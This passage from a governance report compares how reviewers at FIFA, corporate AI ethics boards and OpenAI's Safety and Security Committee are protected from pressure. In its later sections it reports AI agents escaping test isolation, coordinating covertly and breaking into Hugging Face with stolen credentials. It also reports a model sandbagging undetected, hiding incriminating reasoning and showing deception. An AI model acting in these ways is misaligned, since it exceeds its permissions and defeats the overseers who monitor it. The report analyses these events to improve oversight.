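FIFA (2016) replied that Scala had misinterpreted the resolution. It said the council needed to fill vacancies until the next congress and to remove members quickly if they had "breached their obligations". An organisation needs a way to remove a reviewer who takes bribes. But the council would decide whether ethics committee members had breached their obligations, and that committee investigated council members.

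FIFA replaced its reviewers a year later without needing to dismiss anyone. Miguel Maduro, a Portuguese law professor and former minister, had taken over the new governance committee in May 2016, whose job included vetting candidates for senior posts. In March 2017 the committee barred Vitaly Mutko, Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing again for the FIFA council because holding government office conflicted with FIFA's rules on political neutrality. Mutko was also in charge of preparations for the 2018 World Cup in Russia.

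Maduro described what happened next to a committee of the British Parliament that September. He said Infantino was "not comfortable" with the decision and made this very clear, according to Inside World Football's *Maduro blows lid off Infantino’s commitment to reform*. Fatma Samoura, FIFA's secretary general, then visited Maduro in Brussels. Sports Business Daily's *FIFA Governance* (2017) reported that officials warned him that unless he backed down, the World Cup would be a disaster and Infantino's presidency would be in danger. Ødegård's *I find no other way to describe FIFA’s approach* reported that Samoura brought the head of another review body, Scala's replacement as chairman of the audit and compliance committee, to help persuade him.

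Maduro's committee did not give in, and Mutko lost his seat. In May the council proposed replacements for Maduro, for Cornel Borbély, who led ethics investigations, and for Hans-Joachim Eckert, who led the judging chamber. Their terms were over, so the congress only had to elect other people. Borbély and Eckert said they were leaving hundreds of cases unfinished.

According to Infobae (2021), Infantino suggested that FIFA wanted more geographical diversity on its committees. Some of the appointments fit that explanation. An Indian judge replaced Maduro, and a Colombian judge replaced Borbély, who is Swiss. But another European, Vassilios Skouris of Greece, replaced Eckert, who is German. Skouris had been president of the European Union's highest court, so he was not an obvious choice for anyone who wanted an obedient judge.

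FIFA responded to Maduro's testimony by saying it had always respected its committees' decisions, and that people should judge its reforms by future decisions, not by "personal opinions". Inside World Football's *Maduro opens Pandora’s Box. What next for FIFA?* pointed out that FIFA had not addressed the claim that Infantino personally tried to intervene. Soccer America offered an innocent reading of Samoura's visit as a normal exchange between a committee and the administration. Borbély might have helped the British politicians decide which account was right, but FIFA did not let him testify, citing confidentiality clauses in his contract.

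FIFA respected the decision on Mutko to the extent that he stayed off the council. Maduro can only infer why he lost his post, since he had fallen out with Infantino over several matters. Whatever the reason, he had barred an ally of the president and lasted less than a year as chair, which would make most successors hesitate to do the same.

The rule on political neutrality came up again in December 2025, when Infantino gave Donald Trump a new FIFA peace prize at the World Cup draw. FairSquare, a campaign group, complained to the ethics committee that Infantino had broken his duty to stay neutral. By early 2026 the committee had not announced any action. FIFA's ethics code gives a complainant no right to have a case opened, so the silence could mean a confidential investigation, a justified rejection of the complaint or reluctance to act against the president. The council proposes the candidates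 for the committee.

### Advisory boards that companies closed or ignored

FIFA had to wait for a congress to remove its reviewers, but the first outside boards that technology companies set up to advise on AI lasted only as long as the companies wanted them.

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google owns, made an app called Streams that alerted hospital doctors to patients with failing kidneys. In 2016 it asked a panel of outsiders, led by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to examine its health business and publish their findings. In its second annual report, in June 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind to explain how it would make money from hospitals and how closely it was tied to Google. That November Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. DeepMind closed the panel, saying that one designed for a British business was unlikely to suit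 a global one.

The panel's remit covered only DeepMind's health business. Once Google moved that work elsewhere, the reviewers had nothing left to review, and no one had to answer their questions. Google may have had good business reasons to bring its health work together, and nothing public shows that it wanted to get rid of the panel.

Google's own council on AI ethics lasted only nine days. Google announced its eight members on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member quit. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice, so Google was not punishing it for saying no. But since Google could not defend its choice of advisers for two weeks, it would probably have struggled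 to keep them through a dispute over a product.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for four years and sometimes followed its advice. In 2019, for example, Axon accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings.

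Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project within days. The plan had also drawn heavy public criticism, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed, but they seem to have had more effect than the vote. However, the members could resign only once, and their departure left three people on the board and Axon free to choose the replacements.

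In all three cases the company held all the power. The triggers were a reorganisation, a staff petition and advice that the chief executive disliked. A reviewer on such a board therefore has to worry about much more than whether the company will resent a particular finding.

### OpenAI's directors and the people who could leave

In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power that these advisers lacked. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors could not vote its members out, and it could dismiss the chief executive at any time. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

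Within three days, almost everyone the company depended on had turned against the directors. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to remove Altman days earlier. Many of the employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

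Altman was back by 22 November. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had removed him, gave up their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and was joined by two new directors. According to Lawfare, the board's safety-focused members ended up losing their posts instead of Altman.

Nobody had the authority to dismiss the directors. This formal protection failed because the directors controlled the company's name, contracts and code but could not make 700 people come to work. If the staff had left, they would have built the same kinds of models at Microsoft, where these directors had no say. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that giving in was less dangerous.

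The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may have been weaker than it looked. Some probably signed because everyone around them was signing, and moving would have disrupted their work. They might also have lost their shares. The directors had only a few days to guess how many would really go. They also made it harder to persuade the staff by never giving them a concrete example of what Altman had hidden.

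The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in his relationship with the directors and a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had acted quickly, without warning major partners or giving him a chance to respond.

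So the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, and the affair is poor evidence of what would happen if they did. But trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed her complaint, because OpenAI published only a summary and the board that replaced Toner and her colleagues had commissioned the review.

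The crisis also affected staff who had agreed with the departed directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's culture had begun to worry him before the crisis, and that the loss of the three directors deepened that worry. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AI.

### Three dismissals and a resignation in 2026

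A review body gets most of its information from people lower in the organization. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in.

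The researchers gave their side in an open letter a week later and in separate posts online.

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says OpenAI told him verbally, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
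- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad plans. He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The letter adds that he discussed the work with directors and top executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
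- Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly say which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the coverage, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers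 Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and said that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

Either account could be right, or both could be partly right. An AI company has secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal, and a well-meaning employee can still share too much. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An employer may also have legal reasons to say little about former staff. But all three had publicly called in September for AI companies to slow down or take safety more seriously, and vague accusations are hard to rebut.

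Their criticism alone probably does not explain the three dismissals, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development and OpenAI did not dismiss hundreds of people. Their close contact with outsiders better distinguishes the three from other critics. To tell misconduct from retaliation, an investigator would want to know which written policies were in force that summer, when the company's inquiry began, and how it treated employees who shared similar material but had not criticised the company.

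The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wanted OpenAI to preserve monitorability, write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They did not ask the three bodies to reinstate them or to investigate. They also denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to *The Information*, and said that nobody had raised with them a rumour about a shared board memo.

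OpenAI's management replied within about a day that it agreed with the recommendations. None of the three bodies appears to have replied in public. The Safety Advisory Group could hardly have done so, because its members work for the managers who made the decision. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed to ask for the investigation file, because its members are directors. It may have asked privately, but employees deciding whether to speak to an outside evaluator would not know that.

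Their uncertainty matters even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Suppose that on the second day an evaluator asks an engineer about a strange entry in the agents' logs. Before the dismissals, the engineer might have explained it in two minutes. Now the engineer asks a manager, who asks a lawyer, and the answer arrives on the sixth day, too late for a follow-up question. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the manager would sincerely say that the company cooperated.

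OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, firing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him he was fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. If he was right, the company punished an employee for informing the body that was supposed to oversee it. That would be more serious than punishing him for talking to outsiders, which most companies restrict.

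The law makes a similar distinction. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations. He added that it probably shouldn't protect employees who do that, and that this did not settle whether OpenAI had acted properly.

Two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic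 failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

No reporting connects Robinson's resignation with the dismissals, and he blamed the company's culture, not a particular act against him. But when he left, OpenAI's reviewers lost someone who knew how the evidence behind twelve releases had been put together.

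### Which defence answers which threat

These cases involve four ways of getting rid of inconvenient reviewers, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Threat | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal during a term | The power FIFA's council gained in 2016 | Removal only for listed misconduct, which someone outside the organisation must confirm |
| Non-renewal | Maduro, Borbély and Eckert | A single fixed term |
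| Dissolution | DeepMind Health's panel and Google's council | A charter that the company cannot change alone |
| Pressure on staff who inform the body | OpenAI in 2026, if the researchers are right | Protection for staff who report, with clear rules on outside contact |

FIFA's explanation of its 2016 resolution shows why protection against dismissal needs both limited grounds and an independent decision-maker. FIFA said the council would remove only members who had breached their obligations, but the council itself was to judge whether they had. An AI company could let a retired judge or an outside arbitrator decide instead. This would be slow, and a bad member might stay for several months, so the rules could let the other committee members vote to suspend that person in the meantime.

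Single fixed terms work best when they end in different years. If a committee has five members who serve five years each, and one seat falls vacant every year, a chief executive who controls the appointments needs three years to choose a majority. If all five terms ended together, one meeting would be enough, as it was at FIFA. The drawback of single terms is that members leave just as they have learned how the company works. Reviewers might also hope for a well-paid job at the company afterwards, so the rules should bar them from taking one for a year or two.

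Neither protection would have helped Google's council, because Google could have cancelled it even if its members had ten-year terms. To prevent that, the charter could require the review body or an outside party to consent to any change. It should also define the body's remit by activity rather than by department. Otherwise a company could move its most capable model to a new subsidiary and leave the committee supervising the older ones, much as DeepMind's panel lost the work it reviewed when Streams moved to Google.

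Companies should be able to close a review body, because some are badly designed, as Google's may have been. A company could keep that right if it gave six months' notice, published its reasons and let the members issue a final report. Huppert's panel could then have said publicly which of its questions Google Health still needed to answer.

Staff are the hardest to protect, because managers must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. If the safety committee could veto the dismissal of anyone who had briefed it, an employee who expected trouble could send it a memo and become almost impossible to dismiss. A more modest rule would require the company to tell the committee before dismissing anyone who had briefed it or an outside evaluator in the past year. The committee could hear the employee in private, and in a disputed case an outside lawyer could read the confidential file and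 publish only a conclusion. When WADA hired a law firm to examine Beckie Scott's complaint, at least someone other than her critics looked at it.

Clear rules would help the employer too. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was still working out its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry. With a written list of what he could share with METR, the technical contact would have known the limit, and OpenAI could have cited a specific rule if he broke it.

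All these protections work only if the reviewers' opponents need a formal way to remove them, and OpenAI's staff and investors forced directors out in 2023 without one. The directors might have held out longer if they had prepared evidence they could show to employees and had spoken to Microsoft first, though an early warning would also have given Altman time to organise. Dismissing a popular chief executive was also a drastic step that threatened jobs and shares across the company. Delaying one model by a month would have given far fewer people a reason to walk out.

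## The power to stop a release and the information to use it: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a committee to review the company's safety decisions, with Altman as a member. Six months earlier, staff and investors had forced out most of the directors who dismissed him. Altman has since left the committee, which has gained the power to halt a release and has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But the committee learns about OpenAI's models mainly from the company's managers, and outsiders don't know what those managers told it before OpenAI's most serious safety incident.

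### From an advisory group to a committee with a veto

Four directors led the original Safety and Security Committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), its first task was to evaluate the company's safeguards over 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security, so the people who ran the safety work were helping to review it alongside Altman, their boss.

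Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had dismantled an OpenAI AI safety team only weeks earlier. Two leading safety figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had also left that month, and Leike had criticised the company as he left.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June. According to OpenAI's announcement at the time, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined while Altman was still a member.

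In September 2024 the board adopted the committee's recommendation to make the committee more independent. Kolter became chair, and the other three members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

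This was a real improvement because it took managers out of the vote, and a chief executive can hardly check his own launch decisions. But managers would still control most of the evidence. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and the committee would hear regularly from safety and security teams who work for those leaders.

### What the attorneys general secured

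OpenAI then wanted to restructure to raise money more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware obtained very similar ones. Five of these terms determine what the committee can do.

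- The committee belongs to the foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it or choose its members.
- A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.
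- On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

When a committee is short of time, it matters whether a release needs its approval or goes ahead unless the committee vetoes it. A company that needs approval has to wait until the members are satisfied. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about which power the contract gives the committee, and the contract is not public.

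The power to go beyond the thresholds may be just as useful, because OpenAI wrote those thresholds before it knew what its newest models could do. A committee that could only check whether the company had followed its own policy would have to approve a model that posed a danger the policy didn't mention.

The duty to consider only the mission protects a director who angers shareholders by voting to hold back a profitable model. The duty probably does less to change how directors think. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that it can stay ahead only by releasing the model and earning money from it. That director would vote as a shareholder might want while considering only the mission.

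In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change was that OpenAI could no longer weaken the committee quietly. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Some of the committee's powers remain unclear to outsiders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, noted that OpenAI had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI also hadn't said which of its decisions count as safety and security matters. The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

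### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's main policy for these decisions is its Preparedness Framework, which sets a lower threshold ("High") and an upper one ("Critical") for dangerous capabilities. A release decision goes through four steps.

1. OpenAI's staff test what the model can do in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research, and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders sometimes run tests too.
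2. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It then advises management.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can ask for more information, request a delay, require further safeguards or halt the release.

The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it can formally intervene before the release stage. But Kolter has described it asking for data before a "final review", which suggests that it does much of its work late in the process.

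Late review puts part-time members in an awkward position. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finishes its work on a Thursday, Altman approves the release on Friday, and the launch is the following Wednesday. The committee then has a weekend and two working days for its review. A member who wanted to repeat a test that takes a week would have to ask for the launch to be postponed, and would have to decide whether the test justified the delay before knowing what it would show.

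The committee also sees evidence that others have condensed, so it could miss a result somebody left out in good faith, as in the earlier power-grid example. It can ask for more, and Kolter says it often does, but its members first have to notice that something is missing.

OpenAI may also be less committed to the advisory group than the four steps suggest. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can fine it for breaking that policy. Not For Private Gain found that the newer policy doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the responsibilities it has under the Preparedness Framework, and largely covers models released to outside users. The coalition therefore questions how committed OpenAI still is to the older, stricter policy.

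### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. But in May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had also delayed other models. When asked about resistance, he said there had been no pushback.

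This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management wants, but it is thin. Kolter's testimony, as the coalition reports it, doesn't include the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Management may have accepted them because it respects the committee, or because they lasted only a few days and did the company little harm. A request to hold back a flagship model for three months, with a competitor about to launch, would be a much harder test.

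Evidence of an active committee also helped OpenAI, because Musk had accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. That may help explain why the public learned in a courtroom what Kolter would not tell a reporter six months earlier, though it is no reason to disbelieve sworn testimony.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The committee's most important known decision concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It slowed the release and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

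On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough for release in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The committee must therefore have cleared Astra, or at least chosen not to stop it. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in either its 1 September account or its release-day summary, *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026).

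The committee had no written standard to apply. OpenAI had intended to specify safeguards for Critical models before it built one, but it had not updated the framework in time. The test results were also mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests that testers had disguised to get past its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra stayed within its instructions more reliably. But Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected.

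A sensible committee could have approved Astra on this evidence, or asked for another month to study the monitoring problem. Tomek Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had been working on the cause of that problem. OpenAI dismissed him within weeks of the release. It is not publicly known whether the committee ever heard from him or his team.

Later evidence cast some doubt on the decision. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had never tried to attack forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 56 percent of the time. The tests differed, and Astra often seemed to realise that the institute's was a simulation, so the committee did not necessarily make a mistake.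 But the contrast shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on the developer's tests alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed outside tests by the institute and by the evaluator Apollo Research, so the committee's members could have seen some independent evidence before the launch.

On the same day as the institute's report, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception and more likely to exceed its instructions than earlier ones. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came a day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, a commercially bad time to make it. The company published the safety report for the next version,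 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

Jackson called this a "seemingly unilateral decision" by the company. The committee may have had nothing to do with it, or may have insisted on it in private. Managers may also have dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. A review body that managers take seriously will often have little to stop, so a short list of vetoes doesn't prove it is weak. But outsiders can't credit the committee with a decision that OpenAI has attributed only to its managers.

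### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

The power to halt a release is little help when a model does damage before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They copied private code from Hugging Face and got into OpenAI's own research systems.

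GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and so was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped from test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted, but Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident the most serious. The coalition pieced together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

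- From 12 May, agents exchanged messages on an improvised internal message board. A team at OpenAI noticed them that month but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
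- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI made its role public and said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation.

The last entry is the committee's first publicly known involvement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told the committee about the messages in May, the warning in June or the crash in July. According to Сизов's report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety.

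Either the members knew in June and misjudged the danger when they agreed that the tests could continue, or nobody told them, which would be a fault in how information reaches them. The second seems more likely, because the responders didn't think the problem was serious enough to stop the tests, and staff rarely take a minor alert to a committee of part-time directors. Kolter has the right to see what the company's directors see, but that would not have helped unless someone had told those directors.

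Managers also lacked information. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The committee could have asked in advance whether they were, but asking that requires members or staff who know the testing programme well.

One remedy is for OpenAI to require staff to tell the committee within a day whenever a model gains access to something outside its test environment, even if they think it harmless. Reporting would then not depend on anyone's judgment of what is serious. The automatic alarm that WADA's working group proposed after the Chinese swimmers' case would work on the same principle. The drawback is that the committee would receive many unimportant reports, which someone would have to read.

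The committee is also an awkward choice to oversee the investigation, since investigators ought to ask whether the committee itself should have known more. The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents behaved. Someone with no role in OpenAI's governance would be better placed to examine what the company's leaders and directors knew.

### The critics' case

The critics' most practical complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI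 that "ensures safety".

Lack of money cannot be the reason, since the foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion. The company must lend the foundation any staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee has no staff of its own, the foundation's directors have probably not insisted on any. They may have arranged help without announcing it. But employees on loan would depend on the company for their careers, and after the dismissals in October 2026 they might be careful about what they told the committee.

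The critics also object that almost the same people sit on both boards. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the foundation's eleven directors were also on the company's board. When they supervise the company, they are largely supervising themselves, a problem WADA mostly ended in 2023.

A decent argument for the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans, staff and problems, while a separate board might know only what managers chose to tell it. But Kolter can already attend those meetings without a vote. If the other committee members could do the same, they would keep most of the information without sharing responsibility for the company's commercial decisions.

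The coalition counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and Taylor's company builds products on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's conflict is the closest to the committee. He runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's assessment from autumn 2026, also lists him as a shareholder in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

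These ties don't determine how anyone votes. D'Angelo already ran Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But when he approves a model, an outsider can't tell whether his investments influenced him. One of the agreement's measures for managing such conflicts is annual training that reminds directors who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission. The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training.

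The last complaint is that the committee publishes nothing about its decisions. OpenAI must publish an annual report on progress toward its mission, and the coalition wants the report to include when the committee used its powers and what managers told the committee about incidents. Kolter has some reason to appeal to confidentiality, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and staff may speak more freely in private. The committee could still publish a list of the models it reviewed, the dates and whether it asked for changes. CAS also deliberates in private, but it publishes many of its rulings with reasons.

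OpenAI's broader answer is that its conduct shows it takes safety seriously. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back larger runs for longer. It also delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes its precautions at each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release. These steps may have reduced the danger more than anything the committee did. But management made most of these decisions, and the committee exists for cases where management decides badly.

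### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI's most direct response to its critics was to appoint Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI risk. He joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model might threaten its makers.

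Christiano doesn't sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment, made weeks before the deadline, therefore met the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the foundation. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum and suspected a public relations move. A company interested only in good publicity could have found someone much less likely to embarrass it, though the timing does look convenient.

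In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies might soon automate their own research and lose control of the far more capable systems that resulted. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these figures were rough and subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he did not want people to read his decision as an endorsement. He wrote that they should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

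By that standard, outsiders can't yet judge the committee he joined, because they can verify so little of what it does.

Christiano has kept stating his views publicly. In November he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now", and put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A member who contradicts the company in public is unlikely to approve a model just to avoid conflict. But he has only one vote, and if the other members stayed on, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board. It is also unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to stop work on better algorithms, because the agreement explicitly lets it halt releases but doesn't mention stopping research.

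His government work could create a conflict of interest. The foundation's announcement said he still had a position at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to work with the center, which then had a different name. Someone with both jobs could help the government examine a company he helps govern. He might judge OpenAI's models too leniently, or officials might press him to use his committee vote in the government's interest. There is no public sign that either has happened, and his knowledge of government testing is useful to the committee.

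WADA bars the leaders of national anti-doping agencies from holding a similar double role in government. OpenAI could at least publish which matters Christiano stays out of in each job.

### Which kinds of pressure the design keeps out

The committee's design protects it much better against some kinds of pressure than others.

| Point of pressure | What protects the committee | What remains open |
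|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company's board has no say as a body | The foundation's directors, including Altman, fill the seats |
| Governing seats | The chair and one other director serve only the foundation | The other nine directors sit on both boards |
| Money | The company must provide reasonable resources free of charge | The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares |
| Removal | California must get notice of changes to the committee's authority | The agreement gives individual members no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
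| Power and information | The committee can halt any release | Managers control most of what it learns, and its power before release is unclear |
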